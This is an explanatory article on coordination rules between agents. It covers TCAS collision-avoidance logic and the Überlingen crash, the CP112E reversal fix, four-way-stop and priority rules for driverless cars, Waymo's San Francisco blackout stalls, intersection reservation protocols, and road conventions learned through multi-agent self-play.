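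Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a last resort for when that fails. Serious work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, engineers first tried designs in which the aircraft didn't cooperate. These proved impractical, partly because the two aircraft's manoeuvres have to complement each other, which requires a reliable radio link.

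### From a radio reply to an order

TCAS relies on transponders, radios that reply automatically when another radio queries them. An encounter goes through four steps:

1. **Interrogation.** The TCAS computer queries nearby transponders, about once a second when an aircraft is close. The replies reveal the other aircraft's distance and altitude, and successive replies show how fast it is approaching.
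2. **Time estimate.** The computer divides the distance by the closing speed. The result, called tau, approximates the time left until the aircraft are closest. At a closing speed of 900 knots and a distance of 12 nautical miles, tau is 48 seconds.
3. **Traffic alert.** If tau falls below a first threshold and the aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
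4. **Resolution advisory.** At a second threshold, the crew hears an order such as "climb, climb". The pilot should start to respond within five seconds and reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute.

The thresholds are shorter near the ground, where longer ones would set off too many unnecessary alarms.

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic alert (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 |
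| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

If TCAS relied on time alone, slowly converging aircraft could get very close before it issued an order. At a closing speed of 36 knots, they would be only 0.35 nautical miles apart when tau reached 35 seconds. TCAS therefore also uses distance, and above 20,000 feet it can issue an order at 1.1 nautical miles however slowly the aircraft are closing.

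To choose a direction, the computer projects its own aircraft climbing and descending, and compares how far apart vertically the two aircraft would be at their closest approach. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. At most cruising altitudes, the target separation is 600 feet. A pilot in level flight who responds as expected to an order given 35 seconds before the closest approach will climb or descend by about 700 feet, which is enough even if the other aircraft stays level.

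### One message with a fixed meaning

The message between the computers restricts which orders the receiver can choose. If the first aircraft to detect the threat selects a climb, its computer sends a message limiting the other computer to downward orders. The second computer still selects how strong its order should be. The first repeats its message every second until the climb order ends.

Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier, so the other receives the message before choosing a direction. If both choose at the same moment, they may choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a 24-bit number that identifies its transponder, then reverses its choice. This rule is as arbitrary as "eastbound first" at the tunnel, but it always breaks the tie because no two aircraft should have the same address.

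TCAS falls between a silent right-of-way rule and open bargaining. The computers send each other a signal but no counteroffers, and they can't weigh the two flights' reasons. Their designers fixed the signal's meaning beforehand, whereas in the Cat and Dog game two language models had to guess what a light meant. If no message has arrived, the computer chooses a direction from the aircraft's positions and movements alone. This often works, since the higher aircraft usually does best by climbing and the lower one by descending. The same method lets TCAS avoid an aircraft without TCAS, as long as that aircraft's transponder reports its altitude.

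A fixed signal can still confuse the people who must follow it. The order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The FAA explains that a later version replaced it with "level off, level off". The new order is harder to misunderstand, although it is sometimes stronger than necessary and takes aircraft further from their assigned altitudes.

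Even a weak response to an order helps if it is in the right direction. The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) describes two Boeing 737s that received "climb" orders at their maximum certified altitude. In one case, the pilot climbed only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation that the other aircraft gained by descending. In the other, the pilot decided the aircraft couldn't climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly following its "descend" order.

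### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II Version 7. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision from the flight recorders.

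| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS orders "climb" | TCAS orders "descend" |
| 33 | Copilot points out the "climb" order; captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | Crew is descending |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
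| 22 | | TCAS orders "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent; controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller, who was working alone and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict too late. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone system, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

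The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed as the Boeing descended.

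Both crews were following their training, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Tupolev's flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator taught its pilots to put TCAS first. Like the two fleets of cars in the tunnel, the crews had learned opposite rules, either of which might have worked if everyone had used it.

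The BFU criticised the international documents on TCAS for being incomplete and partly contradictory, and for letting pilots use their judgement where TCAS needs a single response. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller had priority.

The same problem had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS order. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, and nine people on board the 747 were seriously hurt.

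### Which instruction prevails

TCAS orders now take priority over controllers' instructions. The BFU recommended this in October 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, then adopted stronger rules that took effect in November 2003. If the two conflict, the pilot must follow the TCAS order and tell the controller as soon as possible. A controller who knows that a crew is responding to TCAS must not give the crew a contrary instruction.

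TCAS takes priority over the controller partly because it has better information about altitude. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS updates every second, while a controller's radar takes 4 to 10 seconds, and the altitude on a controller's screen can lag by as much as 500 feet when an aircraft climbs or descends suddenly. A controller also has to notice the danger, find a solution and explain it by radio.

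The second reason is coordination, and it would hold even if the controller had perfect data. Once the computers have exchanged their message, each crew's order is safe only if the other crew follows its own. A new instruction to one crew breaks this coordination, and the other crew may never hear of it.

EUROCONTROL describes another case in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend just before TCAS ordered it to climb. The pilot kept descending. The pilots of an ATR 72 turboprop coming the other way were following their own TCAS order to descend and had to go much lower than TCAS first required, which brought them into conflict with a third aircraft. If both crews had followed TCAS, each aircraft would have moved only 300 feet and they would have passed 600 feet apart.

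The priority rule still has exceptions. The FAA allows pilots not to follow the order if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it, but they must not manoeuvre against the order. EUROCONTROL is stricter and advises pilots to follow the order even when they can see another aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one or misjudging its movement. In one case, the pilot of a small jet saw a Boeing 747 and descended to avoid it, despite an order to climb. The 747 was descending too, but this was hard to see because its nose was still pointing up. The two aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally.

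### When a pilot doesn't obey

A priority rule doesn't guarantee that pilots will follow it. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) describes radar monitoring around Boston in which most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly to TCAS orders, and a fairly high percentage moved in the wrong direction. The FAA later reported that better training and software had greatly reduced such problems, and that most pilots who did not respond could see the other aircraft or were approaching parallel runways.

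If the other aircraft moved unexpectedly, Version 7 could reverse the orders, so that the aircraft told to climb would descend and the other would climb. But it kept the original orders as long as its projection showed that they would work. The projection assumed that its own pilot would obey, but didn't assume the same of the other aircraft.

A simplified example shows why this kept useless orders in force. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and both are descending at 1,500 feet per minute, although one has an order to climb. The table gives the vertical separation they would reach if one of them began switching to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. In this example, the pilot takes 2.5 seconds to react and then pulls up firmly, at about a third of a g, which is the response TCAS expects to a reversal.

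| Seconds left when the order comes | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| 26 | 1,060 feet |
| 15 | 510 feet |
| 10 | 260 feet |
| 6 | 70 feet |

With 15 seconds left, the disobedient pilot's computer calculates that "climb" will produce about 510 feet of separation, so it keeps the order, although the pilot is still descending and the real separation will be zero. The computer can repeat this mistake every second. Once an immediate climb would no longer work, it is also too late for the other aircraft to climb instead.

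The tie-break made this worse because only the aircraft with the lower Mode S address can start a reversal in a coordinated encounter, and the other must follow. If the disobedient pilot is flying the aircraft with the lower address, the obedient pilot's computer can't reverse the orders. It has to wait for the other computer, which is designed on the assumption that its own pilot will obey.

TCAS also required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically, in the direction that suited the new orders, before it would reverse them. This condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust TCAS less. But it could block a reversal when both aircraft were descending together at similar rates, because they might never get 100 feet apart. The BFU concluded that the conditions for a reversal were not met at Überlingen.

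### What Change CP112E does

A EUROCONTROL project proposed a correction called Change Proposal 112 Enhanced, or CP112E. It has two parts:

- The computer monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the pilot isn't following the order, the computer stops assuming obedience and uses the observed speed in its projections.
- It relaxes the requirement for vertical separation before a reversal.

In the example, the disobedient pilot's computer would now detect that both aircraft were descending and project a separation of zero. It could then order its own pilot to keep descending and change the other aircraft's order to "climb". With 15 seconds left, this would again produce about 510 feet of separation, but the pilot who has been obeying would now have to change direction.

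AI agents may need a similar check on themselves. A car's communication software might send a promise to yield while a human driver or another program keeps the car moving. The software should then compare the car's actions with the promise and withdraw it if they differ.

Zeitlin and colleagues also estimated how often the old logic failed when both aircraft had TCAS. One large European airline had two such events in 14 months and about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 events per million flight hours. They estimated that each event had a 0.46% chance of ending in a collision. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, this comes to roughly one collision every four years. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two events, and the 95% confidence interval for their frequency runs from 0.57 to 17 per million hours.

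### What a risk ratio means

To test the change, researchers ran simulations of more than a million encounters at a time. They counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Specialists generally reckon that about one in ten of these would be a collision. The main measure was:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with TCAS ÷ probability of a near-collision without TCAS

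Suppose a set of encounters produces 1,000 near-collisions when no aircraft has TCAS and 23 when every aircraft has it. The risk ratio is then 2.3%. TCAS failed to prevent some of those 23 near-collisions and caused the others. The risk ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a flight is, because it leaves out how often such encounters occur. It also depends on the traffic patterns and pilot behaviour in the simulation.

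In these simulations, a pilot who responded began to climb or descend after five seconds. A pilot who didn't respond continued as if TCAS had given no order, which sometimes meant moving in the wrong direction. The research organisation MITRE used a model of US traffic, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a model of European traffic and an ICAO model that blends data from both regions. The table gives the risk ratios when both aircraft had TCAS.

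| Traffic model | Both pilots respond, either version | One responds, Version 7 | One responds, CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

One unresponsive pilot raised the risk about fourfold in the US model and 42-fold in the ICAO model. CP112E recovered only about a seventh to a quarter of the lost protection. It did better in a model built around the specific problem it was meant to fix. There, Lincoln Laboratory found that it reduced near-collisions by 46%, but by only about 10% if pilots responded slowly.

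The 42.2% figure calls for some caution because a European team that also used the ICAO model got 11.0% with Version 7 and 7.0% with CP112E. Zeitlin and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both teams found that the change helped, so this finding is more reliable than any single estimate of how much an unresponsive pilot reduces safety.

Lincoln Laboratory's results also suggest that an encounter can be riskier when the other aircraft has TCAS but its pilots don't respond than when it has no TCAS. In the ICAO model, Version 7 had a risk ratio of 28.6% against aircraft without TCAS and 42.2% against aircraft with TCAS whose pilots didn't respond. This is likely because the message and the tie-break committed the responding aircraft to a plan that the other aircraft wasn't following. CP112E narrowed the gap, with risk ratios of 26.2% and 32.0%, respectively. In the European model, Version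 7 had a risk ratio of 23.1% in both cases.

### The cost of preparing for disobedience

CP112E also led to near-collisions in some encounters that Version 7 would have resolved. One possible cause is that altitude measurements lag behind an aircraft's movement, so a computer could wrongly classify a pilot who has just started to respond as disobeying.

Lincoln Laboratory used the European model to compare the risk of keeping Version 7, measured as the rate of near-collisions that CP112E would have prevented, with the risk of upgrading to CP112E, measured as the rate of those that Version 7 would have prevented. When every pilot obeyed, upgrading was riskier, although its risk was only about one near-collision in 10 billion flight hours. The two risks were equal when about 99% of pilots complied. Below that level, the risk of keeping Version 7 quickly rose to about seven times the risk of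 upgrading.

Monitoring had shown that compliance above 99% was unrealistic, so the case for upgrading was strong. The pilots in these studies were mostly confused, slow or following someone else's instructions. An agent that deliberately exploited its partner's caution would be a different problem, because it could disobey knowing that its partner would adapt and give way.

The new reversal logic became part of TCAS II Version 7.1, whose standard was approved in June 2008. Version 7.1 is still the current TCAS II standard, alongside a newer system, ACAS X, whose logic researchers have examined with formal proofs. The FAA expected older versions to stay in use where regulators allowed them, but the change helps even if only one of the two aircraft has it. When one pilot did not respond and only one aircraft had CP112E, the risk ratio was 9.4% in the US model and 21.7% in the European one,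 slightly lower than with Version 7 on both aircraft.

### Too little time near the ground

CP112E helped least at low altitude. In the model built around the problem it was meant to fix, it reduced near-collisions by about 50% in most altitude bands but by only 24% in the lowest. In that band, orders come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot needs some of that time to respond. If the computer waits to check whether the pilot is obeying, it may have no time left to act on the result.

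Version 7's timing limits leave only a short window for reversing an order. According to the BFU, a reversal could come no sooner than nine seconds after the first order and no later than four seconds before the projected collision. If the first order comes 35 seconds before the projected collision, the window is 22 seconds. If it comes 15 seconds before, the window is 2 seconds. In the second case, even the earliest possible reversal would come with only 6 seconds left, which in the earlier example produces 70 feet of separation, still within the limit for a near-collision.

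A shorter wait would allow earlier reversals but would also reverse more orders that pilots were about to obey. Longer warnings would give the computer more time to distinguish these pilots from those who were not going to obey, but would cause more unnecessary alarms around busy airports. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS gives no climb or descend orders, and crews have to rely on controllers and their own eyes.

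## Priority rules for driverless cars

The two crews at Überlingen had learned opposite rules about whose instruction comes first. Road law tries to prevent such disagreement by ranking instructions in advance. A police officer directing traffic overrides a traffic light, a light overrides a sign, and a sign overrides the default rules. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna, contains this ranking. The United States is not a party to it, but American drivers follow much the same order.

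The higher layers adapt better to the situation but can fail in more ways. A default rule needs no equipment, while a light needs power and an officer has to be visible. When a layer fails, drivers follow the one below. A driverless car therefore has to know the rule for each layer and work out which layer is in force.

### The four-way stop

At a four-way stop, every approach has a stop sign. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop and then let whoever arrived first go first. Drivers who arrive at the same time give way to the one on their right.

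Suppose cars arrive together from the north, east and south. The southern car has the eastern car on its right, and the eastern car has the northern car on its right. The northern car has no car on its right, so it goes first, then the eastern car, then the southern one.

If a fourth car arrives from the west at the same moment, every car has another on its right, so all four must wait under the rule. The three ships with conflicting duties had the same problem. California's statute doesn't resolve this case, because the tie-break in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21800* mentions only two vehicles.

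The deadlock ends as soon as any car moves. If the northern car goes, the eastern car has nobody on its right, and the other two can follow in turn. A complete rule would therefore need to name only the first car, such as the one from the northernmost approach. Human drivers usually settle who goes first with a wave or by edging forward.

Driverless cars could instead wait for random periods. If each of the four picks one of ten waiting times, there is an 81% chance that only one car has the shortest wait. Otherwise two or more start together and have to stop and pick again. A fixed rule would work every time, but only if every carmaker used the same one.

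Cars can also disagree about which arrived first. Suppose two carmakers both treat arrivals less than half a second apart as a tie. One car stops, and about half a second later another stops on its right. The earlier car measures a gap of 0.55 seconds and goes because it was first. The later car measures 0.45 seconds, treats this as a tie and goes because it is on the right. With a different limit, the same problem occurs when the gap is close to that limit. Each car also has to check that the other is waiting. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving, includes the same precaution.

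### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. California drivers must stop at a dead signal before proceeding. If two drivers arrive together from different roads, the one on the left generally yields, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

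The cars had the right rule, but some also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for an answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline, and the city replied with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
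| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own sites have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of problems to the city reach their peak |

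Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fell into the regulator's category for cars that can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

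Waymo points out that some of the stops didn't happen at dark signals, since the total includes delays from ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Even if they all had, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four dark signals crossed. But a few stopped cars can block a street for everyone behind them. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

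The emergency hotline also backed up. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that busy staff left many incidents unreported.

### How a safety check became a queue

Suppose remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, there is no backlog. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes to reach the front. If arrivals then fall back to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

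The real numbers were smaller than in the example. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals over 11 hours, or about 11 a minute, and asked for help at only some of them. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car. But a backlog forms at any scale once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In the example, halving the share of cars that ask would cut requests to 30 a minute and prevent the backlog.

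The check was also least useful when demand for it was highest. Suppose a car's cameras always recognise a dark signal but mistake one in 10,000 working signals for dark. On an ordinary day, perhaps one signal in 2,000 is dark, so about one in six reports of a dark signal is false. The check makes sense then, because a car that treats a working red light as a stop sign could pull out in front of traffic that has a green light. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are dark, only about one report in 90,000 is false.

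Staffing remote support for average demand works if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a blackout gives every car the same problem at once. Any check that requires a separate answer for each agent can be overloaded this way, whether the answer comes from a remote worker, a server or a negotiating partner. A designer can avoid this by sending one answer to all the agents, or by giving them a default to use if no answer comes in time. The default has to be safe even when hundreds of agents use it together, which rules out stopping in a traffic lane.

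Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. That would have helped, but the distinction between a management failure and a software fault is less clear here, because the demand for staff arose from the software being designed to request help and wait.

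The order in which staff answer requests matters too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the oldest request first doesn't help if that car is stuck behind another waiting car. Smith suggests that staff might need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

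### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when cars' requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that in a regional outage, cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

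The regional message replaces hundreds of separate answers with one when individual checks are least useful. It won't help a car at a single broken light. After the San Francisco blackout, a video from Atlanta showed three Waymos stopped side by side at a broken light, blocking one direction of the street, according to the Miami Herald. The light was flashing red, which means the same as a stop sign. The video doesn't show why the cars stayed there.

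### When the officer disappears from view

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over how they respond to people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, says the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped as ordered, then moved when it lost sight of the officer.

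The recall was a software update, which Waymo had finished on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the notice. The other recall, over cars entering closed freeway lanes, had no permanent remedy yet, so Waymo stopped using freeways. Driverless cars in Austin had ignored police before, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

An officer's order is harder to follow than a traffic light because the gesture may last only a second. Suppose an officer stops a car at a green light and a truck then passes between them. The car needs to remember the order while its cameras can't see the officer, or it will obey the green light and go. It also needs a rule for when the order ends, such as a wave to proceed or good evidence that the officer has left, so that it doesn't wait indefinitely. TCAS avoids this difficulty by repeating its message until the order ends.

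### Standoffs between robotaxis

In early November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab in Austin ended up between two Waymos. One had reportedly turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while the other pulled up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs by one passenger in the Cybercab. The three-brand standoff filmed in Austin the month before was a separate incident.

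If the passenger's account is right, priority was clear, because a car in the wrong lane has none. But rules about who may go forward don't settle who has to back up. The Cybercab couldn't reverse until the Waymo behind it moved, so either the Waymo in front had to back out or two cars from different companies had to reverse in the right order.

Cars from the same company can also get stuck. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a 2024 video in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van while a third, trying to pass the van from the other direction, blocked their way out. An expert quoted in the article says such standoffs happen because each car acts independently to stay safe.

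A rule could decide which car backs up when two can't pass. On steep, narrow roads in California, it must be the car going downhill. On a flat street, the rule would need another tie-break, such as distance to the nearest gap. Designers could write the rule or let cars learn one, as simulated cars have done. A car that always backed up would also clear the street, but people could take advantage of it.

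### Reserving a path through an intersection

Cars that could exchange messages would have more ways to avoid these problems. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed replacing traffic lights with bookings in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), and set out a fuller protocol in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). A computer called the intersection manager handles the bookings by radio:

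1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, lane, intended turn and size.
2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path to find which tiles it would occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it refuses.
4. After a refusal, the car slows down and makes a new request. It may not enter without a confirmation.

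Suppose an eastbound and a northbound car are each 5 metres long and travel at 12 metres a second. Their paths cross in a patch 3 metres square, which is 15 metres into the intersection for the eastbound car and 6 metres in for the northbound one. The eastbound car has a reservation to enter the intersection at time zero, so it will occupy the patch from 1.25 to 1.92 seconds.

The northbound car asks to enter at 1 second. It would occupy the patch from 1.5 to 2.17 seconds, which overlaps with the eastbound car's time, so the manager refuses. The car then asks to enter at 2 seconds. It would reach the patch at 2.5 seconds, more than half a second after the eastbound car has left, so the manager can accept. The northbound car loses one second, while a red light might have held it for 30.

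The cars negotiate in real time only in a very narrow sense. They make proposals and revise them after a refusal, but they don't offer reasons or bargain with one another. The message format is a pre-agreed convention, and the usual policy is first come, first served. Because one manager keeps the record, two cars can't hold valid claims to the same tile at the same moment.

In their 2004 simulations, Dresner and Stone found that the reservation system performed two to three hundred times better than traffic lights, measured by delay, the extra time a car needs compared with crossing an empty intersection. A ratio this large mainly reflects how close the system's delay came to zero. For example, cutting the delay from 25 seconds to 0.1 seconds is a 250-fold improvement that saves 24.9 seconds. Every simulated car was autonomous, and none turned.

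First come, first served can cause more delay than traffic lights, as Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) showed with constructed cases in *Paradoxes of Reservation-Based Intersection Controls in Traffic Networks*. Where a busy road meets a quiet one, each car from the quiet road can interrupt a stream of traffic that a light would have let through together. Shorter delays at an intersection can also attract drivers to routes that then become congested. The intersection manager could use a different policy if someone chose one.

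### Human drivers and lost messages

Because human drivers can't book tiles, Dresner and Stone kept a traffic light for them in *Sharing the Road* (2007) and let autonomous cars with reservations cross on red. But the intersection manager had to leave room for a human driver in any lane with a green light. Sharon and Stone explain in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017) that this approach offers little benefit until about 90% of cars are autonomous. Even then, a group of 20 cars has only a 12% chance of containing no human driver.

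Sharon and Stone instead used sensors to detect approaching cars driven by people, so the manager only had to keep clear the paths those cars might take. In their simulations, autonomous cars saved time even when they made up only 1% of traffic. This makes reservations more practical for today's roads, though the sensors must detect every approaching car driven by a person.

Lost messages delay cars but shouldn't cause a crash. If the manager's confirmation never arrives, the car waits and resends its request while the tiles reserved for it stay empty. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, both the request and the reply get through 81% of the time, and a car needs 1.23 attempts on average.

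Late messages are more dangerous. At 12 metres a second, a car that carries out an instruction half a second late can be 6 metres from its planned position. In *Crossroads* (2017), Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava had the manager attach a time to each instruction, which the car carries out then instead of on receipt. A breakdown inside the intersection can still cause a pile-up, because closely spaced reservations leave cars little room to stop.

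A manager at every minor junction would be expensive. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, let cars broadcast their claims directly to one another and used a fixed ranking to settle conflicts. In simulations of light traffic, this system caused less delay than a four-way stop. It works because every car uses the same ranking, just as TCAS settles conflicts between aircraft by comparing their Mode S addresses.

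A blackout could disable a manager as easily as a traffic light. If cars may never enter the intersection without a confirmation, they would all wait, as some Waymos did in San Francisco. The rules need to let them switch to a four-way stop when the manager stops responding. But a car that receives nothing may only have a broken radio, while cars on the other road are still crossing at full speed with valid reservations. It has to stop and check that the others are stopping too before it takes its turn to cross.

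## Conventions learned in multi-agent training

People wrote the rules for ships, aircraft and four-way stops, but AI agents can develop conventions that nobody wrote through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more. In self-play, the program's partners are copies of itself, so each copy's habits shape what the others learn.

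### How self-play settles on a rule

Suppose a program learns to drive through the tunnel and can see which end it is at. At first it goes half the time from either end. An eastbound car's payoff from going, minus its payoff from waiting, is 3 − 26*w*, where *w* is the probability that the westbound car goes. When *w* is 50%, going earns 10 points less than waiting, so training makes the program go less often. The same happens at the other end.

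Suppose that chance leaves eastbound cars with a 12% probability of going and westbound cars with a 10% probability. Going is then worth 0.4 points more than waiting for the eastbound car, but 0.12 points less for the westbound car. Training therefore raises the eastbound probability and lowers the westbound one, which widens both differences. Eventually eastbound cars always go and westbound cars always wait. If chance had reversed the two probabilities, the same training would have produced "westbound first". Two runs can therefore learn opposite rules even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices.

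### Road rules from a simple reward

*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of learned conventions in simulated cars. A car earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. The reward didn't depend on lanes, traffic lights or right of way.

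The cars still learned to use all three. At a busy intersection, they mostly stopped for one state of the traffic light and went on another. With eight cars, they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. At an intersection copied from a real one, cars yielded to whichever had arrived first about 85% of the time.

Heavier traffic and poorer perception both encouraged these habits. A car alone at an intersection has no reason to obey a light, and cars that trained in heavier traffic ran fewer red lights. With few cars on the road, they circled the intersection as if it were a roundabout instead of forming lanes. Each car measured distances with simulated lidar, and the researchers blanked some of its rays at random. Cars that lost 25% or 50% of the rays followed lanes more consistently than cars with perfect sensors. A car that sees badly has more use for a traffic light because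 it is less able to spot gaps in the cross traffic and slip through on red. When cars lost 75% of the rays, however, they no longer learned well.

Some of the learned rules were arbitrary. The cars received the light's state as one of three numbers, with no indication of which meant "stop", so the researchers had to watch each trained program to learn which number it treated as red. On a one-way highway, the faster cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of normal practice in countries that drive on the right. All the cars in a simulation shared one neural network, so the experiments don't show whether cars from separate training runs would have understood one another.

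### What larger simulations have shown

Driving simulators have since become much faster. Gigaflow, a 2025 system, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. Its cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that more self-play steadily improves driving and that the skills carry over to real-world observations.

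However, safe driving doesn't require human road rules. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the program on real streets. They then tested which rules the cars followed.

| Situation | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn that requires a lane change first | 128 | Correct lane in all but one |
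| Side road meets main road | 63 | Side-road car yielded in 41% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking across | 64 | Car yielded in 85%, usually by passing behind |

No cars collided in the side-road tests, although the car on the main road gave way more often than the one facing the yield line. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, behaviour changed in only one of the 63 tests, so the cars were using something else to decide who went first. This worked between copies of the same agent, but a human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

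The line may have had so little effect because the reward didn't penalise cars for failing to yield there and the cars had perfect information about nearby traffic. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that the line would have been more useful to cars with worse sensors.

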